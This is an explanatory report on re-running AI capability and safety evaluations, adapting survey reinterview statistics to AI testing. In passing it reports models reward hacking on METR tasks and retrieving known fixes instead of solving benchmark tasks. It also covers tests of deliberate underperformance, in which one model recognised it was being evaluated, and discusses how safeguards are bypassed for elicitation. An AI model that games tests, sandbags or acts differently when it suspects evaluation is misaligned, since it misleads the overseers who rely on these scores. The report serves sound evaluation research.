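# Replicating Dangerous-Capability and Safety Evaluations of Deployed AI Models

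## What is re-run, and where the two re-run designs come from

An AI evaluation is a test, run under fixed conditions, of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities look for abilities that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping with chemical or biological weapons, or acting for long stretches without human oversight. Developers such as OpenAI run these tests on their own models. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also run them, as do non-profits such as METR, which estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. The scores inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what protections. A single score can mislead because it may change when the test is repeated, may stay the same but be wrong, or may be right about the system in the laboratory but wrong about the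 product the public uses.

Re-running the evaluation helps with each of these problems, but no single kind of re-run helps with all of them. Survey statisticians faced the first two problems decades ago in interviews with people. They developed two ways of interviewing a person twice, one to measure how much the answers vary and the other to check whether they are true.

### One task, from set-up to threshold

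A "capture the flag" challenge is a common form of cyber task. The evaluator sets up a target computer with a weakness, hides a short string of text (the flag) where only an intruder could read it, and tells the model to find it. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, the AI Security Institute reports using this format extensively. One advantage is that a program can check the result.

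A language model only produces text, so the evaluator wraps it in a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the output and helps the model recover from errors. The system under test consists of the model, its prompts, its tools, the scaffold and any safeguards still switched on. The evaluator gives this system a budget of time and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The system usually gets several attempts because models choose words partly at random, so it may find the flag once and miss it the next time. A grader then determines the outcome of each attempt. Here the grader is a program that compares two strings, but for open-ended tasks it may be a human expert or a second model working from a rubric. If, for example, the system finds the flag in 4 of 10 attempts, its score is 40%.

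The evaluator combines that score with scores on other tasks and compares the result with a threshold. AISI uses "capability threshold" to mean a specific ability that indicates potentially severe risk and should trigger action to reduce that risk. AISI says it aims to decide in advance which results would count as crossing the threshold.

An error at any of these steps can go unnoticed in the final score, and the grader should be checked more carefully than it usually is. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of the model GPT-5.4. METR's first estimate of the model's time horizon (a measure of how long a task a model can manage) was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes were reward hacking, meaning that it had exploited a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. Disqualifying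 those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

### Can it, does it, is it stopped?

The same target computer can serve three different tests. In a capability test, the evaluator asks the agent to break in, gives it good tools and switches off whatever might make it refuse. In a propensity test, the evaluator gives the agent an ordinary administrative job on the same network and watches whether it breaks in without being asked. In a safeguards test, the evaluator leaves the protections on and a skilled attacker tries to get the agent to break in anyway.

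A refusal spoils a capability test because it hides what the model could have done, so AISI lists breaking safeguards among its methods of elicitation, the effort to get a model to show what it can do. In a safeguard test, the refusal is the result. The evaluator therefore has to know which kind of claim is being tested before scoring or repeating an attempt.

OpenAI sorts evaluation claims into capability, safeguard performance and comparisons between models, and leaves propensity as an open question that needs more work. Propensity tests do exist. Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when high scores might lead to it being retrained to forget or kept from release. The model answered correctly, but Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment evaluation in 52% of those samples, against 0% of the comparison samples.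 An agent that captures a flag without cheating has shown the capability whatever the model believed about its situation, but good behaviour that coincides with suspicion of a test is weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

A model also differs from the product built on it. A model's weights are the numbers produced by training, and on their own they only turn a sequence of tokens into probabilities for the next one. A deployed product combines the weights with a system prompt, a reasoning setting, tools, a scaffold (OpenAI calls it a harness), input and output filters, and account controls. The developer can change any of these without changing the weights or the product's name. AISI gives web search, longer context windows and access to fine-tuning as examples of changes after release that could justify a new test. A new agent framework from a third party can have a similar effect even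 if the developer changes nothing. A model's name is therefore not enough to identify what someone tested, or what a second team should test again.

### Four things called replication

People use "replication" for at least four activities: reanalysing old data, repeating a procedure, having another team repeat it, and measuring again with a changed method. METR's work on time horizons is a good example of how these differ.

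METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes a skilled human, runs a model on the tasks, and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to complete the task, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the value of $t$ at which the curve predicts success half the time.

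Re-analysis applies different statistics to existing results, without new runs. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting program penalised large values of $\beta^2$, which made every curve a little too shallow. For a strong model, whose 50% point lies near the edge of the available tasks, a curve that is too shallow crosses the 50% line at too long a task length. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that correcting the mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, though the models had not become weaker.

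In the same note, METR edited the data for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on trivial tasks had been keeping the curve flat.

Outsiders can do this kind of work too, since METR publishes its data and code. Without any new runs, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the final estimates. The doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10% in every variant. Accounting for failed human attempts, an adjustment METR had called reasonable but infeasible for its March note, raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. METR's own rough correction for noise in the task lengths lowers the horizon for Opus 4.6 by perhaps 25–40%.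 The growth rate therefore looks considerably more robust than any one model's horizon.

Repeating the procedure produces new data from the same tasks, system, budget and grader. METR does this on a small scale in each evaluation by launching six independent runs per task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A full repeat would presumably change outcomes mostly on the mixed tasks, though others could change too, since each task was run only a handful of times.

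If another team repeats the procedure, the operators, machines and unwritten habits also change, even if the protocol stays the same. Agreement between the two results is then stronger evidence, but disagreement is harder to explain. Only about 15% of METR's tasks are public, so an outsider working alone can redo the statistics but not the whole measurement.

Finally, an evaluator can measure again with a changed method. METR first gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest it had recorded, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version of the measurement, Time Horizon 1.1, under which the figure was 5 hours 20 minutes. Between the two measurements, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, revised 53 existing tasks, and moved from its own evaluation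 software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI.

The 31-minute increase has several causes. METR also ran the old tasks on the new software and got 270 minutes, which suggests that the new software lowered the estimate by about 19 minutes and the new tasks raised it by about 50, though chance affected both changes. These changes are much smaller than the confidence intervals, which run from 110 to 1,268 minutes for the first figure and from 170 to 729 for the second. Other models' estimates changed more, rising by 55% for GPT-5 and falling by 57% for one version of GPT-4. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it accepts a slight change in the quantity it is estimating in exchange for a better suite. That seems reasonable, but it means that the second figure neither confirms nor refutes the first.

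METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, some would have needed large changes to the scaffold, and some were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. The 320-minute figure also predates the March correction, so Opus 4.5 was re-measured and re-analysed within about three months. In November METR changed how it measures models again, with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of them, METR's researchers scored evaluations that the models had designed and considered none of them useful. That scoring relied on human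 judgement rather than a program that looks for a flag.

### Asking people twice

A reinterview repeats all or some of a survey's questions with someone who has already answered them. The practice is nearly as old as sample surveys; *Measurement Error Studies at the National Center for Education Statistics* (Salvucci, Walter and colleagues, 1997) traces it to work that the statistician Mahalanobis published in 1946. Survey organisations reinterview people to detect interviewers who have made up data, evaluate interviewers' performance, estimate response variance, or estimate response bias. This standard list of purposes comes from a 1991 overview by Forsman and Schreiner. Response variance is the variation in answers when the same procedure is repeated. Response bias is the expected gap between a procedure's answers and the truth, as some preferred procedure defines it.

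The first two purposes are to check on the staff. The other two concern the measurement and call for opposite designs. According to Salvucci and colleagues, a reinterview rests on two assumptions. The first is that it is independent of the original interview. The second is that it either takes place under the same general conditions as the original or yields "true" values with the help of reconciliation, in which the interviewer shows the respondent the two conflicting answers and asks which is correct.

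To estimate variance, the interviewer repeats the questions exactly, in the same mode (by telephone, for example), and doesn't reconcile answers that differ from the first interview, because any improvement to the procedure would distort the estimate. To estimate bias, the survey organisation deliberately tries to improve on the first interview. It sends its most experienced interviewers, looks for the most knowledgeable respondent even if somebody else answered the first time, rewords questions or adds probes, and reconciles the differences.

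In *The 1992 Teacher Follow-Up Survey Reinterview and Extensive Reconciliation*, a US Census Bureau paper, Jenkins and Wetzel complain that measuring variance exposes inconsistent answers but does little to explain them. Their own study tried to find the reasons, but the reinterviewers could see the original answers on the form, and the second interview produced very few differences.

Morton, Mullin and Biemer (2008) recount that failure in *Using Reinterview and Reconciliation Methods to Design and Evaluate Survey Questions*, but kept the steps apart in their own work. In the 1999 field test of a US survey on school health, interviewers questioned 256 people, then 242 of them again about two weeks later, without telling anyone the first answers. Survey methodologists afterwards held 84 reconciliation interviews by telephone with people whose answers had differed. Most discrepancies arose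 because respondents had counted different things under the same question each time. Others came from faulty recall, interviewers' typing errors, and real changes at the school between the two dates. Discrepancies in an AI evaluation could have similar causes: an ambiguous task, a bug in the grader, or an unannounced update to the model.

Reconciliation asks people to choose between two answers, so it is not much use for finding the truth when both are wrong. Morton and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Brick and Morganstein in which specially trained interviewers probed people's memories in conversation. Brick and Morganstein concluded that this intensive method worked well for detecting bias, and that the traditional reinterview with reconciliation has limited ability to estimate it.

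### From respondent to system under test

The table below applies the survey designs to AI evaluations. AI evaluators have no established practice of sorting their re-runs this way.

| In a survey | In an AI evaluation | Re-run to estimate response variance | Re-run to estimate response bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent | System under test | The same system | The same model with stronger elicitation |
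| Question | Task | Identical wording and files | Clearer wording, repaired faults |
| Interviewer | Scaffold and operator | Same scaffold, same pool of staff | Better scaffold, most experienced staff |
| Mode (telephone, face to face) | Interface and infrastructure | Unchanged | Free to change |
| Recorded answer | Scored outcome | Same grader | More careful grader |
| Reconciliation | Review of tasks on which two runs disagree | None | Yes |

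The interviewer's row fits worst. Falorsi, Pallara and Russo (2003) attribute response errors to the respondent, the interviewer or both, and in a survey these are separate people. A scaffold, however, is part of the system under test. When METR compared its two pieces of software on the same tasks, GPT-4o and o3 both scored significantly higher under Vivaria than under Inspect. Whether Vivaria was a better interviewer or METR was questioning a different respondent depends on the estimand, the quantity the study aims to measure. If METR wants to know what the model can do with good support, the higher score is closer to the truth. If it wants to know how a product with one fixed scaffold performs, the score from the other scaffold measures a different product.

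Repeated attempts are also easier to keep independent with a model than with a survey respondent. A respondent may remember the first interview and repeat the old answer to be consistent, which survey statisticians call conditioning. A model with fixed weights carries nothing from one attempt to the next unless the scaffold saves it. Independence can still be lost if the tasks or their answers leak into the training data of a later version. A human grader who has seen the first score is in much the same position as the Census Bureau's interviewers who had the old answers in front of them.

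The mapping is loosest on whether there is a true answer to check against. A school either requires three hours of physical education a week or does not, and someone there can look it up. For a model and a task, there may be no such fact beyond a probability of success under stated conditions, and asking the model cannot settle it, so someone has to read the transcripts. A success is also stronger evidence than a failure. One legitimate capture of the flag establishes that the system can do it at least sometimes, whereas ten failures may show only that the scaffold was poor.

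### Two meanings of "production conditions"

Survey statisticians and software engineers mean different things by "production conditions". To a survey statistician, production is the routine fieldwork that yields the published data, so a re-run under production conditions keeps to the original procedure. To a software engineer, production is the live service that customers use. For the flag-hunting agent, these meanings lead to nearly opposite re-runs. If the first evaluation ran with safeguards off and a specialised scaffold, the statistician would keep both as they were, while the engineer would turn the safeguards on and use the scaffold that ships with the product. From here on, "original conditions" means the procedure of the first evaluation, and "deployment conditions" means the system as its users meet it.

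## How an evaluation score can be wrong: bias and variance

Suppose again that a system finds the flag in 4 of 10 attempts and scores 40%. Another ten attempts might give 30% or 60% (variance). If the scaffold garbles some of the model's commands, even a thousand attempts would give too low a score (bias). The framework survey statisticians use to separate bias from variance also applies to AI evaluations, with one important change.

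### A coin for every task

Hansen, Hurwitz and Pritzker set out the model in a 1964 paper on why people answer the same question differently on two occasions. Biemer's *Simple Response Variance* (2004) explains it with their image of a coin. Each person has a coin with its own chance of landing heads, and each interview is a flip. In an evaluation, each task has the coin instead, so the system succeeds on task $i$ with probability $P_i$ on every run. The model assumes that conditions stay the same from run to run and that outcomes of separate runs on a task are uncorrelated.

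Let $P$ be the average of the $P_i$ over all the tasks the evaluator might have chosen, and let $Q = 1 - P$. If the evaluator picks one task at random and runs it once, the outcome depends on which task came up and on how its coin landed:

$$\text{SV} = \text{mean of } (P_i - P)^2, \qquad \text{SRV} = \text{mean of } P_i(1-P_i)$$

SV is the sampling variance, which comes from the draw of tasks. SRV is the simple response variance, which comes from the flip. Multiplied out, SV is the mean of $P_i^2$ minus $P^2$, and SRV is $P$ minus the mean of $P_i^2$. Their sum is therefore $P - P^2$, or $PQ$. The index of inconsistency is the share of this total that comes from the flip:

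$$I = \frac{\text{SRV}}{\text{SV} + \text{SRV}} = \frac{\text{SRV}}{PQ}$$

Three invented tasks are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Task | $P_i$ | $P_i(1-P_i)$ | $(P_i-P)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always succeeds | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.167 |

The two variances add up to 0.25, which is $0.5 \times 0.5$, and the index is one third. Chance also decides the outcome of one third of the tasks. Biemer gives this share as one interpretation of the index, but the two are equal only if the chance-driven tasks have the same average success rate as the settled ones, as they do here.

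If all three tasks had $P_i = 0.5$, the average score would still be 50% and the total variance still 0.25, but the index would be 1. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) makes the general point that systems with different profiles of success can have the same mean score. This also happens on real benchmarks. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, summarises *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The language models in that work averaged roughly 83% on both a set of questions about small tables of data and a set about whether arguments are logically valid. Their results were more consistent on any single table question than on any single logic question, but the table questions differed more from one another.

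For a score averaged over $n$ tasks with $m$ runs each, drawn from a large pool, the variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\text{SV}}{n} + \frac{\text{SRV}}{nm}$$

More runs per task reduce only the second term. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two terms data variance and prediction variance, and measures both for differences in score between pairs of models. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise came from the choice of questions at a temperature of 0.2 and from the models' own variation at 0.8. (Temperature sets how randomly a model picks its words.) Lowering the temperature made each run more repeatable, but it didn't make the questions more representative, and the total noise stayed about the same.

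### False negatives and false positives

The coin model needs no notion of a right answer. Biemer adds one with a classification model that he and Stokes had described in 1991. Suppose that the system either can do a task or cannot, and let $\pi$ be the share of tasks it can do. A false negative is a recorded failure on a task within its ability, and has probability $\theta$. A false positive is a recorded success on a task beyond it, and has probability $\phi$. The expected score is then $\pi(1-\theta) + (1-\pi)\phi$, and subtracting $\pi$ leaves the bias:

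$$\text{Bias} = -\theta\pi + \phi(1-\pi)$$

Weak scaffolds, crashed machines and overly strict graders produce false negatives. Lenient graders, leaked answers and reward hacking produce false positives. In METR's test of GPT-5.4, for example, reviewers disqualified successes that involved reward hacking.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this arithmetic to a language model that grades answers, where $\pi$ is the share of answers that people would call correct. In their example, the grader passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, which makes the bias $0.3 - 0.4\pi$. A system that is right 10% of the time then scores 36% on average, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. At 75% the bias is zero, although the grader still mislabels 15% of the answers. When a system rarely shows a dangerous ability, a lenient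 grader therefore inflates the score badly, while occasional missed successes lower it only slightly in absolute terms. An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve for $\pi$. Lee and colleagues do this with rates estimated from answers that people have also graded.

The index of inconsistency can miss errors of this kind. Biemer compares several measures of marijuana use from a US drug survey between 1994 and 1996. He estimates that a question about how recently people had used the drug missed 7.7% of the past year's users but almost never counted a non-user. A question about how often they had used it missed only 1.2% of users but wrongly counted 0.8% of non-users. The answers differed partly because occasional users denied recent use but admitted to a few days a year. About 8% of the population were users, so by the bias formula the first question understates use by about 0.6 of a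 percentage point and the second overstates it by about the same amount. Yet the two questions had similar indexes, 9.0% and 10.5%. Biemer asks why anyone would compute the index when the error rates are more informative.

A larger fault in an evaluation can produce less variance than a smaller one. If the evaluator forgets to install a file that the task needs, the system fails every time, which biases the score but adds no response variance, so the task looks perfectly consistent. If the file is missing on one run in ten, the fault produces a bias and some variance. Groves (2004), in his *Discussion* of Biemer's lecture, objects that yes-or-no outcomes confound bias and variance in this way. He also complains that decades of variance estimates at the Census Bureau have given little guidance on how to reduce errors, because the models do not identify causes.

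### More runs, same bias

The mean squared error combines both kinds of error in one number. It is the average squared distance between the score and the true value $\pi$. To split it, write the distance as the score's departure from its own average plus that average's departure from the truth. The cross term averages to zero, which leaves

$$\text{MSE} = E\big[(\hat p - \pi)^2\big] = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Var}(\hat p)$$

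Suppose an evaluator draws 100 tasks from a large pool with the same mix as the three above, and a faulty scaffold makes the expected score 10 points too low (invented figures). With one run per task, the standard error is 5 points and the root-mean-square error is 11.2 points. With ten runs per task, these fall to 4.2 and 10.8. The extra 900 runs reduce the typical error by less than half a point.

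The extra runs also make the reported uncertainty more misleading. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around the score would contain the true value about 48% of the time with one run per task, but only about 33% of the time with ten, because the interval narrows around the wrong number. Adding tasks instead of runs would shrink both parts of the variance but leave the bias unchanged. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a similar pattern in simulations. The usual confidence intervals, which ignore the choice of prompt and grader, covered the target less often as the number of items grew, because that choice shifts every item together. Intervals that accounted for the choice did not have this problem.

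"Simple" response variance also leaves out errors that are correlated across respondents. Hansen, Hurwitz and Pritzker allowed for such errors, which might arise when one interviewer misreads a question to everybody. In an evaluation, one network outage can spoil forty tasks in an afternoon. These errors don't average out across tasks as quickly as the formula implies, so the evaluator has to repeat the whole session at another time, as well as repeating attempts within a session.

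### Randomness in the model and noise in the measurement

The important change in applying the survey model to AI is that results can vary between attempts without any measurement error. A system can capture a flag on one attempt and miss the same flag on another, and both records can be correct. When two interviews disagree about what a school required on a given date, at least one of them is wrong, so all the response variance is measurement error.

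The classification model can accommodate this if "can or cannot" becomes a probability. Let $c_i$ be the real chance that an attempt at task $i$ succeeds, and let $\theta$ and $\phi$ be the chances that the measurement misrecords a success or a failure. The response variance for that task is

$$(1-\theta-\phi)^2\,c_i(1-c_i) \;+\; c_i\theta(1-\theta) + (1-c_i)\phi(1-\phi)$$

The first term is the system's own randomness, reduced by recording errors. The other two come from the measurement. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a faulty server records 10% of real successes as failures but never records a failure as a success. On a task that the system solves half the time, the variance is 0.2475, of which 0.2025 comes from the system and 0.045, or 18%, from the server. On a task that the system always solves, the variance is 0.09, all of it from the server. Inconsistent results on very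 easy tasks are therefore a good place to look for faults in the set-up.

Some measurement noise comes from sources that evaluators don't control. *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026) treats a benchmark score as a random quantity that depends on hardware and low-level software as well as on random sampling of the model's output. Messing cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which infrastructure alone caused accuracy to vary with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points, even at temperature zero.

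Setting the temperature to zero to remove the model's own randomness can change the quantity being measured. The model then takes the most probable word at each step, and Messing notes that this hides how probable the alternatives were. Wang points out that averaging over runs or fixing the random seed leaves the expected score unchanged, whereas lowering the temperature may change it. If customers use the product at a higher temperature, a steady score at zero describes a setting they don't use.

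Other influences look like noise but don't vary randomly between runs. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that the wording of a task, the sampling settings and the surrounding context shift a model's performance systematically. Benchmarks usually contain one wording per question, so the wording shifts every run in the same way, which makes the shift a bias. If the evaluator drew several wordings at random, the shift would show up as variance instead. Whether an error counts as bias or variance thus depends partly on what the evaluator allows to change between runs.

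The same goes for time limits. If the evaluator wants to know whether the system can break in within an hour, running out of time is a real failure, unless it happened because the server was overloaded, which makes it a measurement error.

### Wrong about what?

Whether a score is biased depends on what it is meant to estimate. The table compares the average single-attempt score on the three invented tasks, which is 50% with no recording errors, with five quantities it could be meant to estimate. The fourth row is based on a hypothetical better scaffold that raises the three success rates to 0.3, 0.8 and 1. The fifth is based on a hypothetical mix of real requests in which 90% resemble the task that always fails, 9% the mixed one and 1% the one that always succeeds.

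| Estimand | True value | Bias of the 50% score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a single attempt | 50% | 0 |
| At least one success in 10 attempts | 67% | −17 |
| Success in all 10 attempts | 33% | +17 |
| Single-attempt success with the best known elicitation | 70% | −20 |
| Frequency of success in use | 5.5% | +44.5 |

AI researchers call the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts Pass@k, and the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed Pass^k. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) develops ways to estimate both from a small number of trials. Pass@k suits an intruder who can retry easily and can tell when an attempt has worked, because one success is enough. If the first failure would alert the defender, the single-attempt success rate is a better guide. Pass^k suits a safeguard that has to hold every time, with each refusal counted as a success.

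Frequency in use is measured on different people's requests than the other quantities are, and sometimes different people judge the results. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) studies a benchmark and a set of conversations that it treats as traffic to a deployed system. It estimates one model's accuracy in each area of the benchmark and, for the traffic, the average satisfaction of the people who received the responses. A careful estimate of one of these quantities could be badly wrong as an estimate of the other.

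The evaluator also has to decide whether the tasks matter in themselves or as examples of a larger class. NIST calls performance on the fixed set of tasks "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the larger class "generalized accuracy". Enough runs can make an estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as needed. An estimate of generalized accuracy also has variance from the sampling of tasks, so some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most published conclusions seem to be about a larger class, such as a model's hacking ability, rather than a fixed task, such as carrying out one particular known attack.

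*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that researchers who use a model as a grader state what quantity they are estimating (the estimand), say whether they have corrected the score for bias, and explain which sources of randomness their intervals cover. The same advice would suit evaluations that use any other kind of grader.

### Does a capability have a true value?

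Beyond the question of which estimand to choose, there may seem to be no true value for a score to be biased against, because a model has a success rate only for a given prompt, scaffold and budget. This objection doesn't affect the theory's account of variance, because the coin model doesn't use a true value.

Survey statisticians have faced the same problem with questions about race. In *Estimating Reliability and Bias from Reinterviews*, Biemer and Woltman (2001) accept that a "true race" may not be meaningful for everyone. They propose that the statistician imagine a preferred way of asking, free of whatever makes the answers unstable, and treat departures from its result as bias. For an AI evaluation, the preferred method might allow ten attempts with the best available scaffold and a large budget, and have an expert read every transcript. Bias would then be the difference between an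 ordinary evaluation's expected score and the expected score under the preferred method.

The reply works as a definition, but somebody still has to choose the procedure well. In a rehearsal for the 2000 US census, 2,757 people reported more than one race on the census form, and 2,328 of them reported a single race in a follow-up survey. With the follow-up as the standard, the census overstated the multiracial share by about 3 percentage points. Biemer later estimated an index of inconsistency for each survey separately and got 45% for the census and 94% for the follow-up. He suggests that interviewers may have influenced the follow-up answers, whereas people had filled in the census form themselves. His estimates rest on a statistical model with assumptions he calls questionable, but they are a reason not to assume that the second, more expensive measurement is better.

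Barnett and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Declare and Justify* that how much capability an evaluation must elicit depends on the threat. When the worry is misuse, evaluators have to elicit at least as much as a malicious user could. They argue that this may be achievable if evaluators can fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. When the worry is that a model might cause harm on its own, evaluators must get close to the "true limit" of what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone can currently justify a claim to have done so, because there may be better elicitation techniques that the evaluators don't know, and the model may underperform on purpose. Bias can still be defined relative to a preferred procedure in that case, but the value that procedure defines could be well below the one that matters for safety.

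## Repeating an evaluation under its original conditions

Repeating an evaluation under its original conditions estimates the response variance of its score. The evaluator runs the same system on the same tasks again, without fixing even known faults in the procedure, and counts how many outcomes change.

### The procedure

For the flag-hunting agent, the steps would be as follows.

1. Freeze the system under test: the dated snapshot of the model (or a checksum of the files, if the weights are public), the prompts, the tools, the scaffold and the safeguards.
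2. Freeze the token budget, the time limit, the temperature and the reasoning level. Write down the actual values, since a provider can change its defaults.
3. Freeze the machines and the grader, including the memory available to each task and, if a model does the grading, that model's version and prompt.
4. Decide how to treat crashes before starting, and apply the same rule to both runs.
5. Redraw only what is random. The model gets a new random seed, and the target computer gets a new flag if the first evaluation chose its flags at random.
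6. Run every task again, including those the system passed. Repeating only the failures can only raise the score.
7. Keep the first results from the second team and from anyone who grades its transcripts.
8. Compare the outcomes task by task, and leave the disagreements as they are.

Survey organisations have trouble meeting even the basic conditions. *Response Variance in the 1993-94 Schools and Staffing Survey* (Bushery, Schreiner and Sebron, 1998) describes a reinterview that used the same mode as the original interview and aimed to reach the same person. It reached the same person 80% of the time and a different one 13% of the time; in the remaining cases, nobody gave a name. Only 62% of the eligible schools completed the second interview. Bushery and colleagues suspected that the schools that dropped out had also answered less carefully the first time, so the reinterview understated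 the response variance. An AI evaluator who drops tasks that no longer start properly also risks understating variance, because those tasks may well have the least stable outcomes.

### How the conditions drift apart

The estimates depend on the coin model's two assumptions, that the chance of success on each task stays the same and that errors are unrelated between runs. Biemer says surveys seldom satisfy these assumptions. With AI systems, they can fail in several ways without anyone noticing.

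A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, fixed the versions of their coding agents and the names of their models, but the hosting companies chose which build of each model to serve, and the experiment has no record of those choices. Builds, load and routing can change at any time, so the measured variation includes the effects of any such changes during the experiment. One precaution is to send the same short prompts before, during and after each run and compare the distributions of answers. Even an unchanged model will often give slightly different answers, so the comparison needs many answers to each prompt.

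Sometimes a provider openly substitutes another model. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help with safe cybersecurity requests and refuse risky ones. When a request to Claude Opus 5.5 triggered Anthropic's cyber filter, the service could fall back to the older Opus 5. Saebo and colleagues watched for this, stopped the attempt and recorded a refusal. A team that repeated the evaluation without this check would score Opus 5's responses as Opus 5.5's.

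A second run is not independent of the first if it reuses cached outputs. Some evaluation software can save a model's responses to avoid paying for the same request twice. If the second run uses these saved responses, its outcomes will match those of the first, and the estimated response variance will be close to zero however much the system's responses actually vary. Long transcripts that match word for word may indicate that this has happened. A provider's prompt cache doesn't cause this problem, because it saves only the processing of repeated input and the model still generates a new answer.

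Memory is a subtler threat to the independence of repeated attempts, for instance when a scaffold leaves notes in a folder that the second attempt can read. Saebo and colleagues measured a similar effect by letting GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, keep its context as it moved from analysing a weakness to demonstrating it and then exploiting it. The exploitation phase took 5.3 turns on average, down from 15.2. The validated success rate on risky requests rose by 6 percentage points, but this rise could be chance because it comes from a single run on 50 tasks.

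Published tasks can leak into training data, but this undermines a "repeat" only when it uses a later version of the model. OpenAI found design and contamination problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which agents fix reported bugs in open-source software, and concluded that it no longer meaningfully measured software development skill.

An agent with fixed weights can still look up an answer that someone has posted since the first run. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, tested models on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long coding tasks. It found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked access to the projects' history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. A team repeating an evaluation therefore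 has to freeze what the agent can reach over the network as well as what is on the target machine.

Hardware can also change the chance of success. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of programming tasks for agents, didn't match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the computing set-up. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system killed any task that exceeded this amount even for a moment, whereas the leaderboard's system tolerated brief excesses.

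Anthropic then ran one Claude model with the same scaffold under six levels of resources. Allowing three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% but made no detectable difference to the success rate, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the test became easier because the agent could install large software packages and run tests that needed a lot of memory, so it solved more tasks. With no limit, the score was 6 points higher than under strict enforcement of the recommended amount. On the less demanding SWE-bench tasks, five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

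Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but it hasn't measured the effect. It recommends running evaluations at several times and on several days. For a re-run, it makes sense to alternate the two runs over the same few days, because two runs on one afternoon may share an outage and a gap of several months gives the provider time to change the model.

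### Comparing two runs

The table below shows invented results for a system that attempts 200 tasks twice.

| | Run B: pass | Run B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: pass | 44 | 16 | 60 |
| Run A: fail | 14 | 126 | 140 |
| Total | 58 | 142 | 200 |

The gross difference rate (GDR) is the share of tasks on which the runs disagree, here $(16+14)/200 = 0.15$. If task $i$ has success probability $P_i$ in both runs, the runs disagree on it with probability $2P_i(1-P_i)$, either by a pass followed by a failure or the other way round. This is twice the task's response variance, so halving the GDR gives an estimate of the average response variance:

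$$\widehat{\text{SRV}} = \frac{\text{GDR}}{2} = 0.075$$

The index of inconsistency compares this with the total variance of a single outcome. With $p_A$ and $p_B$ as the success rates of the two runs, and $q = 1-p$ for each, its estimator is

$$\hat I = \frac{\text{GDR}}{p_A q_B + p_B q_A} = \frac{0.15}{0.30 \times 0.71 + 0.29 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.15}{0.416} \approx 0.36$$

The denominator is the rate at which the runs would disagree if each run's passes were spread randomly across the tasks. The two runs in the example disagreed about 36% as often as they would have by chance. The index equals $1-\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters that corrects for chance agreement. The runs agreed on 85% of tasks and would have agreed on 58.4% by chance, so $\kappa = (0.85-0.584)/(1-0.584) \approx 0.64$.

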